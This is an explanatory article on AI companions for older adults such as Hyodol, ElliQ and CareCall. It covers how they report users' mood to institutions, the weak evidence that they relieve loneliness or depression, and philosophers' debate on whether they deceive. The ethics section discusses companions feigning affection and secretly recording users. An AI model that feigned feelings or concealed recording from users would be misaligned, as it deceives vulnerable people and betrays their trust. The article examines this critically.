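# Ethical design of AI companions for older adults: emotional support, depression detection and the risk of overreach

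## What AI companions for older adults do and whom they report to

AI companions for older adults are systems built or used for ongoing social conversation or company. Some have a robot body, while others have only a voice or a screen. Hung, Chiu and Ghodsi (2026), in *Exploring Non-Embodied AI-Based Digital Companions for Older Adults*, note that researchers apply the term to both robots and chatbots if the system aims to provide emotional support and a sense of bonding over an ongoing relationship. Governments, charities and families mostly give these systems to people who live alone. Many also collect signs of trouble, such as skipped meals, poor sleep or low mood, and pass them to relatives or care staff, so what an older person tells a companion may also reach an institution.

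Bang Chun-ja, 78, lives alone in Yongin, south of Seoul. After a difficult divorce and years of work as a single mother, she had major back surgery and fell into severe depression. Her daughter lives far away and has health problems too. Bang's municipality gave her Hyodol, a soft talking doll. According to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, the doll plays a greeting when she comes home, songs when she is bored, reminders to eat and take her medicine, and declarations of love. She told AFP that she prefers it to people because "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt". Hyodol's users can also agree in advance to have recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain sent to their welfare workers.

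### The main kinds

The oldest and simplest AI companions are robot animals. PARO, a robotic baby seal from Japan, senses touch, sound and light, and responds by moving its head, flippers and eyelids. It makes seal noises but does not talk. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) classes PARO, along with the Joy for All cats and puppies, as a therapeutic toy for people with dementia, often used in shared care settings to reduce anxiety without drugs.

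ElliQ, made by the Israeli start-up Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop robot that can hold a conversation and is meant for people who live alone. Two of Berlinger's co-authors work for the company. The robot looks like a small, faceless reading lamp, has a camera and stands beside a touch screen. Its makers wanted it to start conversations, so they had to work out when it should speak. Saslow (2026), in *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*, described their solution in an account of Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the coast of Washington State. The software first estimates how likely the person is to respond, on a scale from 0 to 100, from sensor data and stored information about their habits. The robot speaks if the score is high, and only moves, pulses its light or displays something on the screen if it is slightly lower. The software then ranks a few dozen health goals, including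 rest, drinking enough, medication, movement and contact with others, picks one, and builds a sentence around a stored memory. For example, instead of just asking Worrell how she slept, it might ask about the stomach ache that kept her up earlier in the week and offer breathing exercises.

Hyodol is a doll that combines ChatGPT with scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, wrote after interviewing older people. It asks its owner to pat its head or share a snack. To raise an alarm, the owner holds the doll's hand for more than three seconds, which sends a message to a guardian or the official in charge, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) reports that family members also receive a notification when the sensors detect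 an emergency. *Can AI robots replace family?* reported that the company analysed survey answers and robot data from about 1,230 older people living alone, and that the results suggested the dolls could help find early signs of mental-health risk.

An automated check-in call needs only a telephone. The best-known service is CLOVA CareCall, from the South Korean internet company Naver. A related type of service involves little conversation. 소 (2026), in *충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스*, reported that the Korean city of Chungju planned to start a service in September 2026 that analyses how much a person moves and uses a smartphone. A long period of inactivity prompts an automatic message, then a phone call if necessary, and an emergency team in a crisis.

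General-purpose assistants, which some people also use for company, are probably the most familiar type. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa is the closest thing many older adults have to a care robot, apart from robot vacuum cleaners. People can buy such a speaker without being assessed or put on a list of people at risk.

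### From a phone call to a report

CareCall began in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, as a service that phoned people to ask whether they had a fever. In November 2021, Naver rebuilt it around a large language model for older people living alone. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has a Naver Cloud employee among its authors, describes how information moves through the service.

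A staff member at a public institution, typically a local government, registers the person on a web platform. The person or a legal guardian must first hear what data the service collects, why, and for how long, and must agree. The system then phones at regular intervals, twice a week in the study by Kang and colleagues. It speaks slowly and asks about meals, sleep, health, exercise and trips outdoors. Calls last about a minute and a half on average. Software classifies each answer as "yes" or "no" and compiles a report for the institution's staff. If the person does not pick up, the system tries up to three more times. If those attempts also fail, staff learn of the missed call and must follow up.

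Since August 2022, CareCall has also stored notes from earlier conversations inside the system and used them in later calls, for example to ask again about a sore knee. Kang and colleagues state that these notes cover only daily life and health and leave out names, addresses and diagnoses, so they cannot identify anyone on their own. This protects users if an outsider steals the notes, but it does not limit what the institution knows, because the staff who read the reports registered the users themselves.

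The yes-or-no format is a particular problem for detecting depression. Someone who has stopped going out may have a bad hip, a broken lift or no wish to see anyone, but the system records "no" in every case. Only a person who rings back or visits can find out why.

PARO sends no reports to anyone. When a care-home resident strokes the seal, its sensors detect the touch and its motors move the flippers, but nobody else learns of it unless a nurse is watching. A general-purpose assistant falls between PARO and CareCall. The company that runs it handles the user's words, but by default no relative or care worker receives a report on them. ElliQ can go nearly as far as CareCall. Berlinger and colleagues write that it can notify a caregiver when the user feels unwell, though the company's code of ethics requires the user's explicit permission for any sharing of data.

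CareCall's users may not experience the calls as monitoring. Naver Cloud advertises the service both as a check for warning signs and as someone to chat with, whose gentle voice expresses interest, empathy and comfort.

### How many people use them

Naver's CareCall has the largest documented reach. In August 2024 it operated in 128 South Korean cities, counties and districts and had 30,000 users, twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. Kang and colleagues report 140 institutions and about 30,000 users for March 2025, so user growth seems to have slowed. The Japanese city of Izumo adopted the calls in June 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026). 유 reported in *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어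 사업판 키운다* (November 2026) that Naver had given CareCall its own terms of service and was taking it from local-government care into private healthcare.

Figures for the number of Hyodol dolls in use conflict. The company told AFP in 2026 that around 14,500 were in use in South Korea. *7살 손주 '효돌이'로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) put the number at about 500 across 185 local governments, which would average fewer than three each. The company's count includes privately owned dolls and those in nursing homes, but that hardly explains so wide a gap.

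ElliQ is less widespread. Saslow reported in February 2026 that a few thousand of the robots had gone to older Americans since 2023, mostly through charities and state health departments. Worrell's came free from a regional nonprofit, which covered the subscription of about $700 a year. A more important change came in March 2026, when Washington became the first state whose Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes, covers the robot in full, with no cap on the number of eligible recipients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. The robot is offered through two schemes for people who receive care at home. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) presents it as a service for adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities,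 so not all users will be old. Recipients get the robot on a free lease and can return it through the company or their case manager, according to ElliQ's *Check your eligibility now*.

### Loneliness, isolation and depression

Hung and colleagues distinguish social isolation from loneliness, though buyers of companions tend to speak of both, along with depression, as one problem. An outsider can measure social isolation by how many relationships a person has and how often they see anyone. Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer contact than one wants. Worrell sometimes went several days without seeing another person but told her relatives that she was doing just fine. If that was true, she was isolated but not lonely. A resident of a crowded nursing home can be lonely despite seeing people at every meal.

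Depression is an illness marked by low mood or a loss of interest and pleasure that lasts most of the day for two weeks or more, along with symptoms such as poor sleep, exhaustion, guilt or thoughts of death. It often accompanies loneliness, but people can be depressed without being lonely, and company alone may not relieve it. In South Korea, 22.1% of older people lived alone in 2024, up from 16% in 2000, and depression is about 1.5 times as common among them as among older people who live with others, according to research cited by the newspaper Dawn. The comparison does not show whether living alone led to depression, because bereavement and illness can lead to both.

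Late-life depression is easy to miss because it often does not look like sadness. An older patient may complain of fatigue, aches or a failing memory, and the doctor looks for a physical disease, which the patient may well have too. Memory trouble suggests dementia, and families put withdrawal down to age or grief. Some patients would be ashamed to call themselves depressed. People who live alone also have the fewest people around to notice a gradual change, and this is the main attraction of a device that is there every day.

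Clinicians and researchers commonly use two questionnaires to screen for depression. On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), people rate how often nine symptoms have troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The total ranges from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual threshold for further assessment. The ninth question concerns thoughts of death or self-harm. A two-question version, the PHQ-2, covers only low mood and loss of interest and is scored from 0 to 6. Fierce Healthcare reports that ElliQ's software can prompt its user to complete the PHQ-2.

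The Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS) is a set of yes-or-no questions for older people. The original has 30 questions and the common short form has 15, so short-form scores run from 0 to 15. Kang and colleagues used a cut-off of 5 for minor depressive symptoms and 10 for major ones. Of their 80 participants, all with dementia, 34 scored 10 or more before the calls began, and another 21 scored between 5 and 9. Nurses, not the telephone system, collected these scores during home visits.

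A score on either scale is a screening result, not a diagnosis. Screening means testing people who have not sought help to find those who need a proper assessment. A man with heart failure, for example, may sleep badly, feel exhausted, have no appetite and be unable to concentrate nearly every day. He would score 12 points on the PHQ-9 for those four symptoms, above the usual threshold, even if his mood were good. The GDS leaves out most bodily symptoms for this reason. To make a diagnosis, a clinician must ask how long the symptoms have lasted and what they prevent the person from doing, and consider other causes, such as a thyroid disorder, a medicine or a recent death.

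### Whose interests are at stake

The user, the relatives, the care agency, the public payer and the company all have a stake in what a companion does with such information, and they can want different things from the same conversation. Worrell wanted to stay in her house, and her relatives had already gently suggested that she move to a care centre or closer to family. A person in that position has a reason not to mention a bad week. Relatives want to know that she is safe, and ElliQ's caregiver app lets them follow how much she uses the robot and receive updates. Relatives may also come to rely on a companion. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the doll to Bang, told AFP that it had eased depression among older people living alone, but she worried that families might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents.

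AI companions appeal to care agencies partly because they save labour. In Izumo, the calls replace repetitive work that welfare staff used to do and make up for a shortage of workers. The companions appeal to public payers because they could lower costs. Dor Skuler, Intuition Robotics' chief executive, argued to Fierce Healthcare that even one extra year of independence at home improves a person's life and saves the state money. The state would save that money even if the person was lonely during that year.

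Intuition Robotics has to satisfy whoever pays for ElliQ. Skuler said that the company used to measure how much ElliQ helped the older adult, but that to win over insurers it had to show a return on investment for health plans, which meant adding many features. The company's newer software can alert clinicians when a change in a user's behaviour suggests that they should assess the user.

In a study for Naver, researchers at Yonsei University surveyed the institutions that use CareCall and valued its benefits to them and to the people in their care at 14.4 billion won (Naver, 2026). Almost half of that, about 7 billion won, came from detecting suicide risks. The researchers multiplied the number of risks detected by the future earnings lost when someone dies early, which assumes that every alert prevented a death. Because they measured lost earnings, a suicide counted as a loss of 5.6 million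 won in the oldest age group and 444 million won in middle age. The survey recorded the judgement of officials, and the researchers recommended that future studies also ask the people who receive the calls.

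## Deciding whether to offer a companion: the evidence on loneliness and mood

A council or care home that buys AI companions wants people to end up less lonely or less depressed than they would have been without them. Researchers can't observe how the same people would have fared without a companion, so they estimate it from a comparison group, ideally one assigned at random. Many studies of companions have no comparison group. In others, the comparison group got no service at all, which makes it fairly easy for people with a companion to do better.

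### A randomised trial in Japan

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, tested a robot with older people in their own homes, whereas most earlier trials took place in care facilities. They recruited 73 people aged 65 or over in and around Tokyo who lived alone, felt lonely and were physically and mentally independent. A computer assigned 36 of them to four weeks with BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, and 37 to four weeks without it. Sixty-eight people completed questionnaires before and after. Their average age was 82, and 94% were women.

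The main measure was the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 questions and is scored from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning greater loneliness. Scores fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the other group, a difference of 3.1. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 0.4 to 5.9 points, so the real benefit could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The difference was less than half the 7 points that Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around, a figure from an earlier trial of the robot seal PARO.

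On a scale from 0 to 24, depression scores fell by 2.0 points with the robot and by 0.7 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Contact with friends and relatives stayed at about 37 occasions a month in both groups. The robot apparently neither reduced nor increased this contact within four weeks, although a trial this small could have missed a change of seven contacts a month in either direction.

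Trained human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the replies that BOCCO emo spoke in answer to participants' voice messages. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. Software handled only the scheduled greetings, quizzes and reminders. Murayama and Takase expect similar results from fully automated robots, because people who use those describe similar experiences. That seems optimistic. Their own participants said that human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic, and the trial is equally consistent with lonely people feeling better because somebody answers them at any hour. The 3.1 points are therefore not a reliable guide to what a buyer can expect from a fully automated companion.

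SECOM, the company that provided the service, paid for the trial. Its staff also handed out the questionnaires when they installed the robot and again when they removed it. The company had no part in the design or analysis, and participants filled in the forms by themselves. But everyone knew whether they had had a robot, and people who have just enjoyed a free one for a month may give more favorable answers.

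### What the pooled studies add

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others into one estimate. It pooled eight randomised trials that lasted 2 to 12 weeks and had 611 participants in total. It reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary.

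For depression, the pooled effect was −0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.02. Participants' scores on the 15-point GDS in the CareCall study had a standard deviation of 4.8, so an effect of 0.25 would be about 1.2 points there. For loneliness, Gou and colleagues had only three trials with 190 people. The estimate was −0.67, with an interval from −2.57 to 1.23, which includes both a very large benefit and serious harm. They report no significant effect, but three trials with such varied results cannot rule one out.

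Companionship may have had little to do with the improvement in depression. When Gou and colleagues split the trials by purpose, cognitive training had an effect of −0.40 and companionship had an effect of −0.07, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.33. The two largest trials, which account for 277 of the 611 participants, tested a computer program for cognitive training in Spain and a robot that led hour-long training sessions in South Korea. Neither is much like a conversational companion. The intervals for the two types overlap, so the trials do not prove that training works better, but they provide no good evidence that companionship from a machine relieves depression.

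A later trial also suggests that a structured programme may matter more than chat. According to epocrates' *Smart speaker intervention improves mental health, diabetes control in older adults* (2026), researchers assigned 112 people aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes to either usual care or 12 weeks with a smart speaker programmed to encourage healthy behaviour. Distress scores ended 1.46 points lower in the speaker group on a scale from 0 to 20. Participants' blood sugar and self-care also improved, so some may have felt better because they were physically healthier. The trial was open-label, so participants knew which group they were in.

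Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, are more positive about the effect on loneliness. They pooled 19 studies of social robots and voice assistants, with 1,083 participants, and found an effect of −0.59, close to the estimate of Gou and colleagues. Their estimate looks far more certain because it draws on more studies, but 11 of the 19 had no control group. The results also showed signs of publication bias, which arises when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that lopsided results are natural because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. That would explain why few studies found harm, but not why there is a shortage of small studies that found no effect.

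Surprisingly, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found a larger effect in studies with a control group (−0.88) than in studies without one (−0.40). They conclude that rigorous designs are better at capturing the true benefit. However, results varied widely among the controlled studies. One study, which gave a robotic cat to 18 hospital patients in Turkey, found a far larger effect than those in people's own homes. A few results like that can raise the average of eight studies. Effects were also larger in nursing homes than in private homes, so a council that serves people at home should expect a smaller effect than the headline figure.

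Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, reviewed 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment. Because there were so few good comparisons, they pooled only the changes within the companion groups. Both loneliness and depression improved by a small to moderate amount. Scores on the 15-point Geriatric Depression Scale fell by an average of 1.3 points across seven studies. One person's score has to change by about 1.95 points for even 67% confidence that the change is more than measurement error. A smaller change can be reliable when averaged across a group, but 1.3 points is still modest for the people concerned.

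None of the 17 studies used assessors who did not know which participants had a companion. Only one tested a large language model, so most of the evidence concerns older and clumsier technology than companies now sell. Newer products may do better, but fluent conversation does not guarantee it. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a robot whose developers moved it to GPT-4o. It answered faster and users found it more natural to talk to, but their ratings of its companionship hardly changed.

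### Why scores fall without a control group

Kang and colleagues reported one of the more striking improvements, with the median GDS score of their 80 participants with dementia falling from 8.5 to 6.0 after 63 CareCall conversations over 31 weeks. Of the 34 who began with major depressive symptoms, 15 moved into a milder category, and 9 of the 21 with minor symptoms no longer had them. The study had no control group, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that other influences could explain the change.

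Participants' median memory score also rose from 3 to 4 out of 10, although memory usually declines over seven months in people with dementia. The calls may have helped, but participants may also have done better because they had taken the test before or felt more at ease with the nurse. The same familiarity could lower a depression score.

A smaller study shows the difficulty more clearly. In *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults*, Palace, Sachemechian and Shams (2025) tested a telephone companion, mostly with residents of nursing and assisted-living facilities. They approached 33 residents, enrolled 28 and obtained scores from 23 both before and after four weeks. There was no control group. The design is reasonable for what they called a feasibility study, and it shows that most residents will take the calls. It becomes a problem when the results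 are used to sell companions. LeadingAge, an American association of non-profit care providers, reports in *AI Companions Are Having a Moment* that PHQ-9 scores in the study fell by an average of 5.7 points among residents with more significant symptoms. Such a fall would take someone from 14 to about 8, below the usual threshold.

Some or all of the improvement could have happened without the companion. A PHQ-9 score reflects both a person's usual mood and the events of the past fortnight, such as a chest infection, a quarrel with a daughter or the death of a neighbour. Researchers who select the residents with the highest scores will include many who are having an unusually bad fortnight, and most of those people will be closer to their normal state a month later. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

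Its size is easy to estimate. Let *m* be the average score of all residents, *x* the average first score of the group with high scores, and *r* the correlation between first and second scores, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place and 0 if the first score predicts nothing about the second. If the residents as a whole do not change, then:

expected second score = *m* + *r* × (*x* − *m*)

Suppose, for illustration, that residents average 6, the high scorers average 16 and *r* is 0.6. The high scorers' expected second score is 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 12, a fall of 4 points with no change in anyone's underlying condition. If *r* is 0.43, the fall is 5.7 points.

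Other things could also have contributed to the drop in average score. Some residents of such facilities have just left hospital, and as they recover they sleep and eat better, which by itself lowers their PHQ-9 scores. The high-scoring group had at most 23 members. If it had eight, one person's 20-point drop would lower the average by 2.5 points. Five people enrolled but gave no second score, and if they felt worst, leaving them out would make the average look better than it should.

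Staff may also have helped. Palace is the medical director of RiverSpring Living, a New York care home that is piloting a telephone companion called Meela with nearly 70 residents. CBS News reported that Palace receives bullet points from the conversations and uses them to watch for physical and emotional problems. If a doctor reads that a resident is in pain and treats it, the resident's mood may improve. That is a benefit of the service, but a home without a doctor to read the notes would not get it.

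LeadingAge notes that people with worse symptoms at the start improved more. Regression to the mean produces the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the companion helps those who need it most. Evaluators can check for regression by looking at residents who began with very low symptom scores. If those scores rose while the high scores fell, much of the change is probably regression.

A control group deals with most of these problems because its members also have bad fortnights, recover from illness and get used to the questionnaire. Subtracting their change from the companion group's change removes these effects. In the Japanese trial, depression improved by 2.0 points among people with a robot and by 0.7 points among people without one, so omitting the control group would have overstated the robot's effect.

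A 2026 South Korean study by Lee compared 30 older people living alone with an AI care robot and 30 living alone without one over two months. Zhang and Qin report that changes in loneliness, depression and social isolation differed significantly between the groups, but they give no effect sizes, so the improvement could be large or barely noticeable. They also write that Lee "allocated" people to the groups but don't mention randomization. If keener or healthier people received the robots, the groups may have differed from the start.

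Lee's finding on social isolation would matter most if confirmed, since the robot in Japan had no visible effect on contact with people. The other evidence in Zhang and Qin's review is less encouraging. In an eight-week experiment with 110 older people living alone, a chatbot had no significant effect on isolation. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups of Hyodol doll users, but the decreases were not statistically significant.

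A company may instead compare people who used its product often with people who did not. Zhang and Qin describe a study of 291 older people living alone with a smart speaker, in which frequent users became less lonely over two months. The speaker may have caused this, or people who feel better may talk more to both speakers and other people.

### Whether a companion does better than a person

Some trials compare one device with another. USC describes a 12-week trial with 50 people over 60 who lived alone, half of whom used a standard voice assistant and half an enhanced version. Zhang and Qin report that depression scores fell in both groups. Because everyone had a device, the trial cannot show whether either version was better than no device. Gou and colleagues included it among their eight trials, so at least one control group in their analysis had a device.

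For a welfare budget, the most important comparison is between an AI companion and a human caller. In a University of British Columbia trial with 296 students, texting with a stranger reduced loneliness, but texting with a chatbot did not. This suggests that lonely people benefit from knowing that a real person is replying, which is consistent with the Japanese trial, where human operators wrote the replies.

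But students are a poor guide to people in their eighties. Students live among thousands of people their own age, so a pleasant exchange with a stranger can encourage them to talk to the person in the next seat. A widow who can no longer drive doesn't have that opportunity. She may also be lonely for her husband, whom neither a stranger nor a chatbot can replace. She may find texting a chore and much prefer to hear a voice. On the other hand, someone who rarely hears from anybody may value a human caller more than a student does.

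In 2021, Maninder Kahlon and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published direct evidence that human calls help older people. Their trial included 240 adults, mostly older clients of a meals charity. Over four weeks, lay callers with brief training phoned half of them and listened to whatever they wanted to talk about, while the other half got no calls. Loneliness, depression and anxiety all improved more among those who got the calls. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a phone call may have meant more than usual.

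Human calls and some companions have each done better than nothing, but in separate trials with different people and questionnaires, so a buyer cannot tell from these results which is better. A trial that could answer the question would give one group calls from an AI companion, another group equally frequent calls from a person, and a third group neither. Zhang and Qin call for such comparisons, with both human support and usual care.

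Until someone runs such trials, the decision depends on what people would get otherwise. If a town has no volunteers and a person would sit alone all week, the device should be compared with no company at all, and a small benefit may justify a cheap one. If the town would cancel visits or human calls to pay for the device, it has to do as well as they do, and there is no good evidence that it can. If a paid caller costs $20 an hour, the roughly $700 a year for Jan Worrell's ElliQ would buy 35 hours, or about 40 minutes of conversation a week. Buyers should at least make this calculation, while allowing for the robot's availability at night, when the caller isn't there.

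A person with a depressive illness needs an assessment and may need treatment, and nothing in these trials supports offering a companion instead.

### Who ran the studies and what is coming

Companies were involved in much of this research. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) write in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that early experience suggests the robot may reduce loneliness. Their paper describes the product's development and, like the CareCall study, has a co-author from the company behind the product. SECOM's role in Japan was more limited. Murayama and Takase also registered their trial with loneliness as its main outcome, which makes it harder to select favorable results later. As far as CBS News reports, Palace does not work for the maker of the telephone companion but helps run a home that uses one.

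The three meta-analyses come from university researchers, which makes their methods more independent but doesn't change the studies they pool. Any flaws in those studies carry over into the pooled results, even when the averaging is done carefully.

Buyers should check which outcome the researchers named as the main one. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* describes a South Korean pilot of a smart speaker and automated calls in which depression, anxiety and quality of life all improved. A brochure could truthfully report those improvements, but the pilot's main outcome was caregiver burden, which fell only from 17.1 to 16.2, a change that could be due to chance. The pilot also had no control group.

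Two newer studies address gaps in the evidence. TrialX's *Voice activated personal assistant for depression among older adults* lists a 12-week study for people aged 65 or over who have difficulty leaving home and score at least 10 on the PHQ-9. Participants use an Amazon device to set goals and reminders that might help their mood. Because they need a high score to enter, regression to the mean will almost certainly lower the average, so a lower average will be weak evidence that the device helps unless there is a comparison group. The other study is on dementia. According to UC Davis Health's *UC Davis launches first long-term U.S. study led by nurses* (2026), nursing researchers are observing how care-home residents and staff get on with Abi, a humanoid robot. They are particularly interested in the evenings, when fewer staff are on duty. A long study could show whether people lose interest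 in a companion after the first few months, which trials of 4 to 12 weeks cannot.

### What a buyer should ask for and measure

Before paying, a buyer should ask the seller for the full report of its best study with a control group, including what that group received. The report should give the results in points on a named scale, because "a significant improvement" may be tiny. It should also state how many people the researchers approached, how many refused and how many dropped out. The buyer should ask whether the study tested the version now on sale, and whether the participants resembled the people who will use the companion, since a trial in which 94% of participants were women provides little evidence about older men.

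If the seller has no such study, the buyer can run a small trial. When there are fewer devices than people who want one, a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first, and those who wait form a control group. Murayama and Takase similarly offered their control group the robot afterwards. Most single buyers will have too few people to prove an effect this way. The number needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size, so an effect of 0.25 requires 256 people per group. Several councils could pool their results to reach that number. A pilot with 30 people can still show whether they like the companion, whether they keep using it and whether anything goes badly wrong.

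A buyer who cannot arrange a control group can still reduce the effect of regression to the mean by measuring everyone twice, a few weeks apart, before the companion arrives. The buyer uses the first score to decide who is eligible and the second as the starting point. Most people who were just having a bad fortnight will have recovered by the second measurement.

| What to measure | How to collect it | Reason to reconsider |
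|---|---|---|
| Mood | GDS or PHQ-9, at fixed dates; nobody from the company asks the questions, and a clinician is ready to respond to worrying answers | No more improvement than among people still waiting |
| Loneliness | UCLA scale, on the same dates | The same, or an early improvement that fades |
| Contact with people | Visits, outings and phone calls in the past month, plus the agency's own record of staff visits | Relatives or staff come less often once the companion is there |
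| Refusals | Everyone who gets an offer, with their reasons if they wish to give them | The loneliest people are the ones who refuse |
| Withdrawals | The date and reason, including devices that people have unplugged or put in a cupboard | Many people stop within weeks, or stop because the companion upset them |

Contact with people needs to be measured separately because a loneliness questionnaire can fail to detect a loss of contact. Someone may feel less lonely with a companion while a son who used to visit every Sunday now comes once a month. If the companion later breaks down or the subscription ends, that person is worse off than before. Satake and colleagues found that none of the 17 studies they reviewed had used a validated measure of social isolation, so a buyer who counts visits and calls will have information that most researchers have not collected.

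The main result should include people who refuse the companion or stop using it. Suppose a council offers a companion to 100 people. Thirty refuse, 20 give up, and 25 of the remaining 50 feel less lonely. The seller can truthfully advertise that half of its continuing users felt less lonely, but that is a quarter of the people the council hoped to help, and some of those 25 would have felt less lonely anyway. LeadingAge advises care providers to start with a small group and to be willing to stop if the companion does not help. Stopping is easier if the buyer decides before the first delivery what result would count as failure, and signs a contract short enough to make stopping possible.

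## Designing the relationship: honesty, attachment and contact with other people

Anyone who buys or designs a companion has to decide how it treats the person who lives with it. They must choose whether it claims to have feelings or avoids the subject, whether it presents itself as a grandchild or a machine, and how often, if ever, it starts a conversation. Philosophers debated such choices long before companions could hold a conversation, and much of the debate was about deception.

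### Whether a companion deceives its owner

Hyodol tells its owner that it loves her. In *In the hands of machines?* (2006), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow object to giving older people robot companions. They argue that the benefits depend on people believing that robots are something they are not. They call the practice "akin to deception" and consider it unethical.

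People who use a companion robot usually know it is not alive, but they may falsely believe that it cares about them. A widow who watched a volunteer unpack ElliQ and plug it in may still come to feel that it is pleased to see her and would mind if she fell ill, and that feeling is what comforts her.

Comforting an older person with an AI companion's apparent affection may wrong her because people want more than good feelings. A mother who wants her son's love would not be satisfied to learn that an actor had been phoning every Sunday and imitating him perfectly, however happy the calls had made her. Someone who relies on a companion's affection may likewise lack something she wants without knowing it. This seems a better objection than the one Robert Sparrow made in an earlier paper on robot pets. He argued that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that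 makers act wrongly when they encourage people to neglect it. That seems a weak reason to condemn a comfort in old age, since few people would reproach a widow for talking to her husband's photograph.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, reply that people may benefit from a robot without falsely believing that it is alive. People often treat objects as alive while knowing that they aren't, as a theatre audience weeps for a character. Some benefits also come from the conversations a robot prompts between people, which don't depend on fooling anyone. When researchers filmed care-home residents with PARO, the residents talked more to one another. An 84-year-old man living with the effects of a stroke talked much more to his children once he had a robot dog to show them.

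Robert Sparrow had allowed for this by saying that owners might make their mistake unconsciously, but it is hard to show that someone holds a belief she sincerely denies. It would be more informative to tell people exactly what the machine is and see how much comfort remains. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sherry Turkle and colleagues showed children how two robots worked, and the children still saw the robots as possible friends. Results from children are poor evidence about widows, though, and some results from adults support the Sparrows. The Japanese robot trial and the Canadian texting trial both found tentative evidence that people benefit from knowing that a person is replying. A companion that is honest about being a machine cannot provide that part of the benefit.

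Besides objecting to deception, Sparrow and Sparrow think it wrong to substitute a simulation for real company, even for someone who knows what the robot is. Suppose a care-home resident asks a cleaner to leave her chair by the window. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that when another person gives her wish moral weight, she experiences the decision as an exercise of her own autonomy. A cleaning robot could leave the chair in the same place, but she would lose that recognition and the conversation with the cleaner.

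The Sparrows expect such losses mainly because of money. Staff made up 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs, according to government figures from 2004. They therefore predict that managers will use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended. They find it hard to object to robots that let the same number of staff provide better care. A council can guard against the replacement of staff by protecting the budget for human visits before it orders any devices.

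### Replies from Jecker and Danaher

*Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the bioethicist Nancy Jecker's argument that during a pandemic, robots do not rob older people of human company but "afford companionship where it is lacking". This is a good reason to give a companion to someone whom nobody will visit this week, but a weaker basis for policy, because institutions help to decide who lacks company. For example, a council that cancels its visiting scheme cannot use the resulting loneliness to justify buying companion dolls. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a robot might benefit a prisoner in solitary confinement, but that friendly company would benefit the prisoner far more.

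In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes between a robot that misleads people about the outside world, one that appears to have feelings or abilities it lacks, and one that conceals abilities it has. A companion would do the first if it said that a daughter had phoned when she hadn't, the second if it said "I missed you", and the third if it secretly recorded the user's reply. Danaher doubts that a show of feeling is really deception, because we also judge other people's feelings by their behaviour, and a robot that consistently behaves like a friend meets the same standard. He considers concealed abilities far more serious because they can amount to betrayal.

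Danaher is right to worry most about concealment when a companion looks for signs of depression. A woman who confides in an affectionate doll has more to fear from a report she doesn't know about than from hearing "I love you". His tolerance of feigned feeling is less convincing, even if behaviour is all that counts. Sparrow and Sparrow observe that caring for someone includes taking their hand and wiping away their tears. A tabletop robot that says it is worried suggests behaviour it can't deliver, since it cannot come to the hospital and may stop working when the subscription ends. Designers can reduce the problem by having the robot offer something it can do, such as calling a daughter, instead of saying it is worried.

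Dementia makes honesty harder. Someone may take PARO for a real seal and be calmer for it, and correcting her might only upset her. Leineweber and colleagues reviewed 248 publications and list this trade-off among the unsettled questions in the literature. They searched in early 2023, so their review has little on companions built on the latest language models, and they did not grade the quality of the arguments. A defensible rule is that staff and software never claim the animal is real and answer truthfully if asked, but don't keep correcting someone who is happily stroking it.

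### Human, machine or grandchild

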